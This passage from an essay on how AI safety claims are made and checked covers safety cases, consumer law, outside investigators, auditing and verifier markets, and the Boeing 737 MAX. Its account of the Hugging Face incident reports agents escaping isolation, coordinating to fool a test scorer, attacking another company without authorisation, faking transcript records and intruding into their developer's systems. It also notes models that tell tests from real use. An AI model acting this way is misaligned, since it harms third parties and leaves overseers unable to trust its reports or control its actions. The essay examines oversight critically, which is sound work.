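The reviewers also couldn't tell exactly what Google DeepMind was claiming. The company had not defined "severe harm", specified whether the system included tools and long-term memory, or explained whether "internal deployment" meant a research team or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. In earlier work, Google DeepMind had written that whether a harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" but for society. It is reasonable to let society decide how much harm is tolerable, but a company can still state which harms its evidence covers. The reviewers had to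 write their own definition of severe harm, which included any incident with losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their safety frameworks. The AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since published templates and sketches, including one for the claim that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. It is less clear how often companies have used a safety case to decide whether to release a model. The reviewers could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used its safety case this way or had written it only as research.

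Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the substance of the method. Engineers traditionally start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until the system goes out of use. AI researchers tend to write one at the end, to justify a release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one step in showing that it is safe. A developer that tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has much weaker grounds for confidence.

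### The Nimrod

Safety cases can also fail in industries that have decades of experience with them. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. A recent safety case had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalled that the safety case's writers had left 40% of the risks open or without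 proper precautions, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint presentation.

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect reasons to believe it, and may never ask how the system could kill someone. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". He still considered safety cases invaluable when people used them properly, but he wanted them renamed "risk cases" and wanted their writers to argue that they had controlled the risks. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases.

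The Nimrod's manufacturers wrote its safety case without involving the crews and engineers who worked on the aircraft every day. Few of them knew the safety case existed. The AI equivalent would be a developer writing a model's safety case without consulting the hospitals and software companies that use the model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that frontier developers don't give customers a safety case for the model that they could build into their own safety cases.

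Barrett and colleagues raise a newer worry, that AI can now write a coherent safety case that no human understands. They propose that whoever approves a system should have to show that they can explain the argument, challenge its assumptions, and predict what would happen if conditions changed. They have tried the method on a fictional robotics company but have not yet tested real executives. Even so, if an official had been required to explain why fuel could not reach the Nimrod's hot pipes, they might have noticed the mistake.

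### Can a model be safe by itself?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most safety questions make no sense without specifying how people are using the model. A phishing email may look like any other email, because the danger is in the link or attachment, which the model has no access to. To reliably stop its model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

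Context can also change how much harm an ordinary mistake does. Suppose a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug once in 1,000 answers. In a hospital where a pharmacist catches 19 out of 20 mistakes, one answer in 20,000 leads to a wrong dose. In an app with no pharmacist, it could be one in 1,000. The developer can measure the model's error rate, but can't call the model safe for medicine without knowing who will check its answers.

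Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, and their essay is mainly about misuse. In a short reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe argued that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it. Several kinds of claims about a model alone are sound.

| Claim about a model alone | Does it survive the objection? |
|---|---|
| It almost never produces sexual images of children | Yes, because the content is harmful whatever anyone does with it |
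| It can't carry out a given attack, even with skilled help and the best available tools | Yes, until better tools or methods appear |
| It answers 3% of a set of questions about voting wrongly | Yes, as a description, but the harm depends on who relies on it |
| It refuses 99% of harmful requests | Only as a description, because attackers can make a harmful request look innocent |
| It is safe | No |

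The claim about inability is the most useful of these, because if a model can't do something, no user can get it to. It is also the hardest to prove, since testers may not have found the right method. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that models can now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour, so failure on a test is weaker evidence of inability.

The objection is also weaker for agents that choose their own targets. Someone who wants a phishing email can hide the purpose from the model, but OpenAI's agents chose on their own to attack Hugging Face, and one had noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised. Researchers can study that tendency in the model, although a better sandbox would have prevented the harm.

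Narayanan and Kapoor also want developers to assess marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools. If criminals can get the same help from a search engine, releasing the model may add little risk. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.3-Codex needed this kind of comparison.

### How the law judges safety claims

American consumer law already has a test for claims of this kind. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. If an advertisement claims a particular kind of proof, for example by saying "tests show", the company must have that proof. In other cases, the FTC considers the type of claim, the product, the benefits if the claim is true, the consequences if it is false, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would think reasonable. Companies therefore need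 better evidence when a mistake would do more harm, which is consistent with Rudner's view.

A company can break this rule even if its claim turns out to be true. If a developer advertises that its chatbot never encourages self-harm but hasn't tested whether that's true, it has no reasonable basis for the claim. The rule doesn't apply to obvious puffery, such as calling a chatbot "the friendliest assistant in the world", so companies have some reason to stay vague. But the FTC considers what a reasonable customer would understand, so "safe for children" may imply that somebody has tested the product with children in mind.

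California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith, so a developer with weak evidence could have a defence in California that would fail under the FTC's rule. Because the ban covers risk from frontier models, a developer could also argue that it doesn't apply to statements about a powerful model trained below the compute threshold.

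The FTC may soon have to apply its rule to frontier AI. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The investigation had begun that summer, and Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) says it concerns allegations of unfair or deceptive acts. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) then revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal demands. The FTC asked for marketing materials and for documents about security incidents and safeguards, in demands that are each more than 50 pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

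Asking for both kinds of document could let the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* describes a similar request in 2023, when the agency asked OpenAI for its public statements about its products' capabilities and risks. The FTC has not accused either company of wrongdoing in the new investigation. It may struggle to apply advertising law to a system card, which a company could describe as a technical report that few customers read. But a business that buys a model partly because of its system card is relying on the card much as it would rely on an advertisement.

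### Who has to prove it?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most one failure in 10,000 uses, and a model has passed 3,000 independent tests without failing. That shows with 95% confidence only that the model fails less than once in 1,000 uses, so neither side can prove whether it meets the limit. The developer can then release the model only if the regulator has the burden of proof.

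American law requires a drug company to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but lets the makers of most household goods sell them unless someone shows that they are dangerous. Frontier AI is mostly treated like household goods. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI in effect accepted the burden of proving safety for hacking ability but not for autonomy.

Developers should have the burden of proof for the most severe harms. They have the model and the test results, they profit from the release, and they can make a narrower claim if their evidence is thin. A safety claim can state a level of risk, so developers don't have to prove that harm is impossible. Waymo, for example, has shown only that its cars hurt people less often than human drivers do. One drawback is that a heavy burden keeps useful products from people who need them and favours companies that can afford years of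 testing. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking for less evidence when the possible harm is smaller, as the FTC does.

The FTC's rule requires evidence when an advertiser makes a claim, so a developer that says nothing about safety has nothing to support. A company that publishes a detailed system card takes more legal risk than one that publishes a slogan. For dangerous capabilities, it would be better to require evidence whenever a developer releases a model, whether or not it has called the model safe.

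Once a developer has presented a complete safety case, critics should say which part they dispute. Google DeepMind's reviewers did this when they cited the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures to challenge one step of the argument. A critic who says only that the model might still be dangerous gives the developer nothing specific to answer, since that is true of any model.

### Should critics meet the same standard?

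Developers also make claims of danger, which can be as vague as claims of safety. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that unless the industry slowed down, AI might be able to seize control of the whole internet within six to twelve months by directing a swarm of agents. Amodei gave a time frame, which many people don't, but in the Associated Press's account he didn't explain what this would involve or how likely it was. If nothing happens by September 2027, he could still say that AI had the capability and nobody used it.

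The best argument for holding both sides to the same standard is that false alarms also hurt people. A regulator who believes an exaggerated warning may delay a useful medical system or block a self-driving car that crashes less often than human drivers. Critics can have their own interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that, until recently, much of the evidence that language models increase the risk of biological attacks came from groups with the same few funders. They also criticised studies that did not compare a model's help with what people could find on the internet.

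Readers can examine a claim of danger as carefully as a claim of safety. Barrett and colleagues applied their method to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that warns that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Nobody can measure a system that doesn't exist yet, so the evidence has to be more theoretical. But a reader can still ask what each step of the argument assumes and what would show it to be wrong.

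There are also good reasons to treat the two sides differently. Critics usually can't examine the model, so if they had to produce the same evidence as developers, only developers could raise an alarm. A mistaken warning may delay a release by a month, while a mistaken assurance about a biological weapon could kill thousands of people. Legal penalties for inaccurate warnings would also discourage whistleblowers, who often know only some of the facts.

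The law already restricts developers' claims more than outsiders'. SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies only to developers. The FTC Act mostly covers for-profit organisations, and American courts protect political speech more strongly than advertising. However, Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the FTC's investigation extends to METR, the non-profit evaluator, though CBS News reported only that the agency planned to request information from it.

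Critics should state their claims as precisely as developers do, even if they can't supply as much evidence. The insurers' finding about Austin is a good example. It specifies the cars, the city, the years, the type of crash and the human drivers used for comparison, so anyone can see what would confirm or refute it. The result may rest on only a few crashes, because Waymo has driven far less in Austin than in the other three cities.

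How much evidence a safety claim needs should depend on the action it is meant to justify. A critic who asks a regulator to test a model needs only a plausible reason for concern, because an unnecessary test does little harm. A critic who asks the regulator to ban the model needs much more evidence. Likewise, a developer that wants to try a model with 100 volunteers, who can stop at any time, needs less evidence than one that wants to give it to 100 million people.

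## Can outsiders judge a system they did not build?

Regulators can put the burden of proof on a developer only if somebody outside the company can tell whether the proof is any good. Sceptics doubt that many outsiders can, because they argue that nobody can tell where a frontier model is likely to fail without knowing how developers train one. Few people know this, and most of them work for developers, who pay more than a government or a charity can. On this view, outside auditors will either understand less than the staff they audit or have learned the job at one of the companies.

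The argument is partly right, because some questions, such as how a model picked up a bad habit during training, are hard to answer without experience of training models. But building a model and judging it take different skills. An engineer who can keep thousands of chips working together for months may be no good at breaking into a computer network. A tester who is good at that may need only enough interactional expertise to question the engineer.

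### Government testers

In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, some of them from leading AI companies, and a budget of about £66 million a year. A frontier developer can spend more than that on training one model. The institute still found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex far faster than OpenAI's own testers did.

The institute also caught OpenAI's models misbehaving during its own tests, when its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. OpenAI had taken days to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own testing. The comparison favours the institute because its incident was much smaller, but it is still hard to argue that only developers can supervise their models.

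The incident also shows that outside testing puts dangerous models in more places. The day after the institute's discovery, Irregular, a private testing company, told OpenAI about another incident involving its models.

Even skilled testers need access to the model. The institute relies on agreements with developers to test unreleased models, so a company that disliked its findings could give it less access.

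### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit group, had much closer access to a developer's internal records. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. One agent coordinated hundreds of others and assigned them to projects to fool the program that scored the test. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of those projects. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, whereas OpenAI had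 first said they were trying to steal the answers.

The investigators also found faked records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These transcripts showed an agent running one command when a hidden process had actually run another. All the examples they noticed were small tests, though they could not rule out better fakes that they had missed.

The outside investigators improved the evidence as well as interpreting it. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That method could easily miss agents that had used the message board without attacking anyone. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, including some from the first set. The investigators then ran a check that someone who had never trained a frontier model could devise. They picked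 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If they had found all 100, they could have been 95% confident that the transcripts accounted for at least 97% of the messages.

They did need help from people who knew the system, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was an agent's name, but until their third visit they thought it was a stage of a project. They could not run the unreleased model that had done most of the hacking, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

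The three investigators also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. METR warned that its AI assistants had much worse judgement than human researchers. There is no sign that the assistants covered anything up, but auditors would be safer using a different developer's model to examine Sol's misconduct.

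### What they agreed not to ask

OpenAI set the period under investigation as the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. It chose the start date because a model had first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. Almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They also had no mandate to confirm that no model had gained administrator access to Artifactory before 26 June.

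The two sides agreed on seven questions, which the left-hand column condenses.

| Within the investigation | Outside it |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what instructions they had | Whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern |
| What the agents did, and how their reasoning developed | Whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances |
| Whether they hid their actions or worked together | How training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it |
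| Whether the hacking test itself contributed | Whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were any good |

OpenAI asked for the question about the hacking test. The day before reaching the agreement, METR published a post recommending that investigations of this kind cover the first three excluded topics. Training might have been too hard to cover in six days. But an investigator doesn't need rare skills to ask who saw the alerts in June and July and what they did next. The investigators left that out because the agreement excluded it, so the gaps in this investigation are poor evidence about what outsiders are able to investigate.

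OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, though METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed. METR also acknowledged that, while drafting, it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. METR stands by its conclusions, and I see no reason to doubt them. An accident investigator with a legal right to enter wouldn't face this pressure, because they wouldn't depend on an invitation.

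### The dismissals

About a month after METR published its findings, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the incident, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face and gave no details.

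Korbak said that OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company was still writing its policies for such an investigation while the investigation was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood.

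The other two cases had less to do with METR. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, its IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed.

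Korbak could have been fired for how he talked to METR, and OpenAI could sincerely regard that as a matter of confidentiality, so the two sides don't flatly contradict each other. Outsiders can't judge whether he broke a rule because OpenAI hasn't said which rule or what he disclosed. But METR's report depended on nine people answering candidly, and any employee who has to answer an investigator's questions now has a reason to be more cautious.

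The researchers' careers also count against the sceptics' division between builders and outsiders. Wang had led a team at the AI Security Institute, Balesni was a founding member of the outside evaluator Apollo Research, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Outside bodies can hire people who know how developers work, but those hires may have conflicts of interest if they used to work for the company they are auditing or hope to work there.

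### Assessors inside the company

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it didn't. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would work inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them embedded assessors.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but the agreements give them much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors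 have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff can read models' raw reasoning. OpenAI isn't paying them, but it approves the people Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may publish what it requested and whether OpenAI granted it.

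The most important restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unreleased model did most of the hacking in July, so under these terms the public could not have learned anything about it from Transluce. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the full findings, which is useful if the committee acts on them.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks people should welcome the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but should also say clearly that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. That seems fair, since OpenAI chose capable groups and let them disclose constraints the public wouldn't otherwise know about.

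### Frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues proposed a more demanding arrangement in January 2026. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking, with deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge the developer's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

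The auditor would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if it never goes on sale. The auditor would need access to the model's internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, records of how managers made decisions, and staff. The amount of access would depend on how much confidence the audit is meant to give. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

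The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, so that a reader can tell a brief inspection from a thorough one.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor could conclude | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and takes less on trust | How well the company manages risk more broadly | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
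| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted, across systems and management | How well the company controls the full range of risks | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Has enough access to test whether the company is deceiving the auditor | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet |

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident looks closest to AAL-1. The investigators tested what OpenAI gave them and successfully pushed for more, but they could not search the company's systems themselves. If OpenAI had wanted to hide a set of transcripts, the investigators might not have found out. Readers can still learn a lot from the report, but it does not rule out other problems at OpenAI.

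The top two levels are still at the research stage. Brundage and colleagues want developers and governments to fund pilots of them, and also call for a body to audit the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which American legislators created in 2002 after auditors had approved misleading accounts at Enron, an energy company.

Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or an AI insurance company, all of which might gain from a larger market for audits. The proposal may still be right, but this possible conflict of interest is a reason to take seriously the parts that would inconvenience auditors, including public disclosure of their financial ties and a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor.

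### Licensed private verifiers

Somebody still has to decide what the auditor checks for, and who may do the checking. One popular answer is a market of independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to judge developers. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a limit on how much a model may help someone attack a power grid.
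2. A private organisation applies for a licence and explains how it would test for those outcomes.
3. The government licenses several organisations, which compete for business.
4. A developer chooses one and pays it.
5. The IVO tests the developer's systems, then certifies them or demands changes.
6. The government checks the IVO's work and can take away its licence.

The idea has two main sources. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed "regulatory markets" for AI with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Under her proposal, developers must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Dean Ball's "private governance" is voluntary. As a reward for joining, developers that meet a heightened standard of care get protection from lawsuits over what users do with their models. That protection comes partly at the expense of people who might otherwise have sued.

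Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for independent verification on the grounds that government can't keep up with the technology and nobody should expect an industry to evaluate itself. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, written by a Fathom author for the Washington Examiner, compares the work of an independent verification organization (IVO) to a crash test. An IVO would test the product, while an auditor might only check whether the company kept its promises.

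Judging an AI model is harder than crash testing a car, because car testers agree on the speed, the barrier and the dummy. If a government says only that a model must not give "significant" help to an attacker, the licensed IVOs have to decide what that means, as developers do now. Competition between IVOs might produce better tests, or it might produce several meanings of "safe" and let the developer pick one. To avoid that, the government would have to define outcomes specifically enough for two IVOs to reach the same verdict on the same model, and it would need its own technical staff to do so.

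An early California bill, SB 813 of 2025, would have had private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations audit AI companies. According to The Dispatch, companies that took part would have been protected from all tort claims, or lawsuits for compensation, arising from harmful use of their systems. The bill failed, but legislators introduced another bill on AI auditors, AB 1, in December 2026.

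Other states, including Connecticut, have taken up IVOs through bills, studies and pilots. In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have proposed the Great American AI Act, which the Fathom author says builds on the same model.

### Who pays the verifier?

The obvious objection to independent verification organisations (IVOs) is that developers would choose and pay their own judges. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer wants approval for a model with a 2% chance of causing a $1 billion accident. Its IVO makes a profit of $5 million a year from the developer, and would lose a licence worth $100 million if the accident happened. Approving the model has an expected cost to the IVO of 2% of $100 million, or $2 million. If the IVO refused, the developer would look for a more lenient one, and the IVO could lose $5 million every year. An honest IVO might refuse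 anyway, but it would lose business to those that approve.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay, proposes compulsory liability insurance. If a model had a 2% chance of causing a $1 billion accident, an insurer that had to cover the full amount would face an expected loss of $20 million. It would charge at least that much or insist that the developer make the model safer. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but a careless insurer would lose its own money.

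This is a clever solution for ordinary accidents, but it works less well for disasters because insurers limit what they will pay. With a limit of $100 million, the insurer's expected loss falls to $2 million, the same as the IVO's. The incentive is therefore weakest for the harms that frontier developers' safety frameworks address. Insurance also depends on people being able to sue. If a law like SB 813 protected developers from claims over misuse, an insurer would have little reason to care about misuse.

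Insurers also lack the data to price AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes them drafting exclusions for AI. According to a LawAI post, a similar lack of data hampered insurance against cyberattacks, because companies mostly didn't have to report attacks and kept quiet to protect their reputations.

Supporters have replies to this. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's system for reporting safety problems, and a government backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb. The database would help both regulators and insurers. The backstop would make cover easier to get, but taxpayers, who have no say in the developer's decisions, would bear the worst risks. A few specialist insurers and start-ups are already competing to price AI risk, according to another LawAI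 post, whose author works for one of them. CSIS also wants governments to license IVOs, which would fit reasonably well with insurance because insurers could use IVOs' tests to set premiums.

A simpler reply to the objection about payment is that the developer can pay for a verifier without choosing it. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tried this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit. In the experiment, officials assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI model, and there were far more factories than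 there are frontier developers. But the IVO model doesn't require step 4, so legislators who like the rest of it could have the government assign the verifier.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation regulators faced the sceptics' problem long before AI companies did. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new type of airliner, but manufacturers know far more about their aircraft than it does. In 2019 its acting head told senators that doing all the certification work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. The FAA instead lets some of a manufacturer's employees check compliance on its behalf.

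The FAA once appointed the Boeing employees who did certification work on its behalf, and they reported directly to it. Under a system the FAA introduced in 2005, Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing's managers. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and an FAA office of just over 40 people supervised them.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Engineers classified the software's effects, and that classification determined how carefully they had to guard against a fault in it.

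| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Less margin for safety, more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion, and no single fault may cause it |

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", so it could let the system rely on a single sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing later made MCAS about four times as powerful and let it operate at lower speeds, but key FAA engineers didn't know about the change. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

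A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and the software kept pushing the nose down until the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA's analysts then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, and another 157 people died.

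A panel from NASA and the aviation authorities of nine countries and regions found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees who did the checking. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents had perceived such pressure. A congressional committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information, including the test pilot's result, and that the FAA had supervised Boeing badly.

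The people at Boeing who knew the most gave the wrong rating, and one of them had seen evidence against it, though the sceptics could still blame the failure on the regulator knowing less than the company. The FAA's staff didn't need to be able to design a 737 to ask what would happen if the sensor failed, but they did need the test result and an accurate description of the software. The rating also determined how much scrutiny the software got, just as OpenAI's view of GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy determined whether its safeguards against misalignment applied.

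Congress left delegation in place when it reformed aircraft certification in December 2020. It required the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer picks for this work, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA can't delegate its review of new safety-critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors and limited how hard and how often it could act.

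The same law set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had given managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against the employees who check its aircraft for the FAA, but that managers could still retaliate when they ranked staff for pay and layoffs.

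## What entitles regulators and advocacy groups to set the terms, and who checks them?

Expertise alone doesn't give regulators and advocacy groups the right to define AI safety, so those that want to define it also need to explain where their right comes from. Critics of the FAA thought it had judged the 737 MAX badly, but hardly anyone denied its right to judge, because Congress had given it the job.

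### A say in the risk

The usual argument for public authority is that AI can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Hugging Face, for example, didn't agree to OpenAI's hacking test and had no chance to ask for a stronger sandbox. A developer's customers at least accept its terms of service, but most people an AI accident could hurt have no contract with the company responsible. They can't negotiate with every developer, so they need someone to set limits for them, which in a democracy is the job of the legislators they elect.

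Officials also have to answer for their decisions. Voters can remove the politicians who appoint them, companies can sue them, and judges and legislators can overrule them. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, legislators introduced another bill. Jonathan Snow had to explain his reading of SB 53 to a legislative hearing. But the public can't vote out OpenAI's leaders if it thinks they were wrong to release a model.

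The argument is weaker across borders, because many of the people at risk live outside the country that makes the rules. A model from a San Francisco company could hurt someone in Nairobi, who has no vote in California.

### Consent, fair procedure and good results

Political philosophers use "legitimacy" to mean the right to make decisions that other people have to follow. Some philosophers base it on consent, but David Hume pointed out in 1748 that most citizens never chose their government. He compared a citizen who supposedly consents by staying in the country to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Consent to AI is often no freer. A job applicant, for example, can avoid an employer's hiring software only by not applying.

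Other philosophers think people have reason to accept a decision they dislike if the procedure was fair. A fair procedure usually lets them put their case, learn the reasons for the decision and appeal against it.

Legitimacy could also depend on results. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by relying on their own judgement. For example, someone who wants to take the right dose of a medicine will usually do better by listening to a pharmacist. On this account, even a company could have legitimate authority over safety if following its decisions protected people.

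| | Consent | Fair procedure | Good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Indirect, through elections, and none from people abroad | Hearings, published rules and courts, unless officials act in secret | Mixed: Britain's institute quickly found a jailbreak, but California's definition missed the Hugging Face incident |
| Advocacy groups | From donors and members only | Whatever the group chooses | Mixed: some find broken promises that officials miss, and some exaggerate |
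| Companies | From customers, staff and investors | Whatever the company chooses, within the law | Mixed: they find dangers first, but OpenAI underestimated its own model |

Regulators have the best claim to make binding rules, mainly because of the procedures they follow, so they lose much of that claim when they act without giving reasons. Advocacy groups have a weaker claim to authority, but they also need less justification because nobody has to obey them.

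### Whom does the public trust?

Many people want the government to regulate AI, but fewer trust it to do the job well. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The two questions concern different jobs, so someone could doubt the government's competence and still prefer that it, rather than companies, set the rules.

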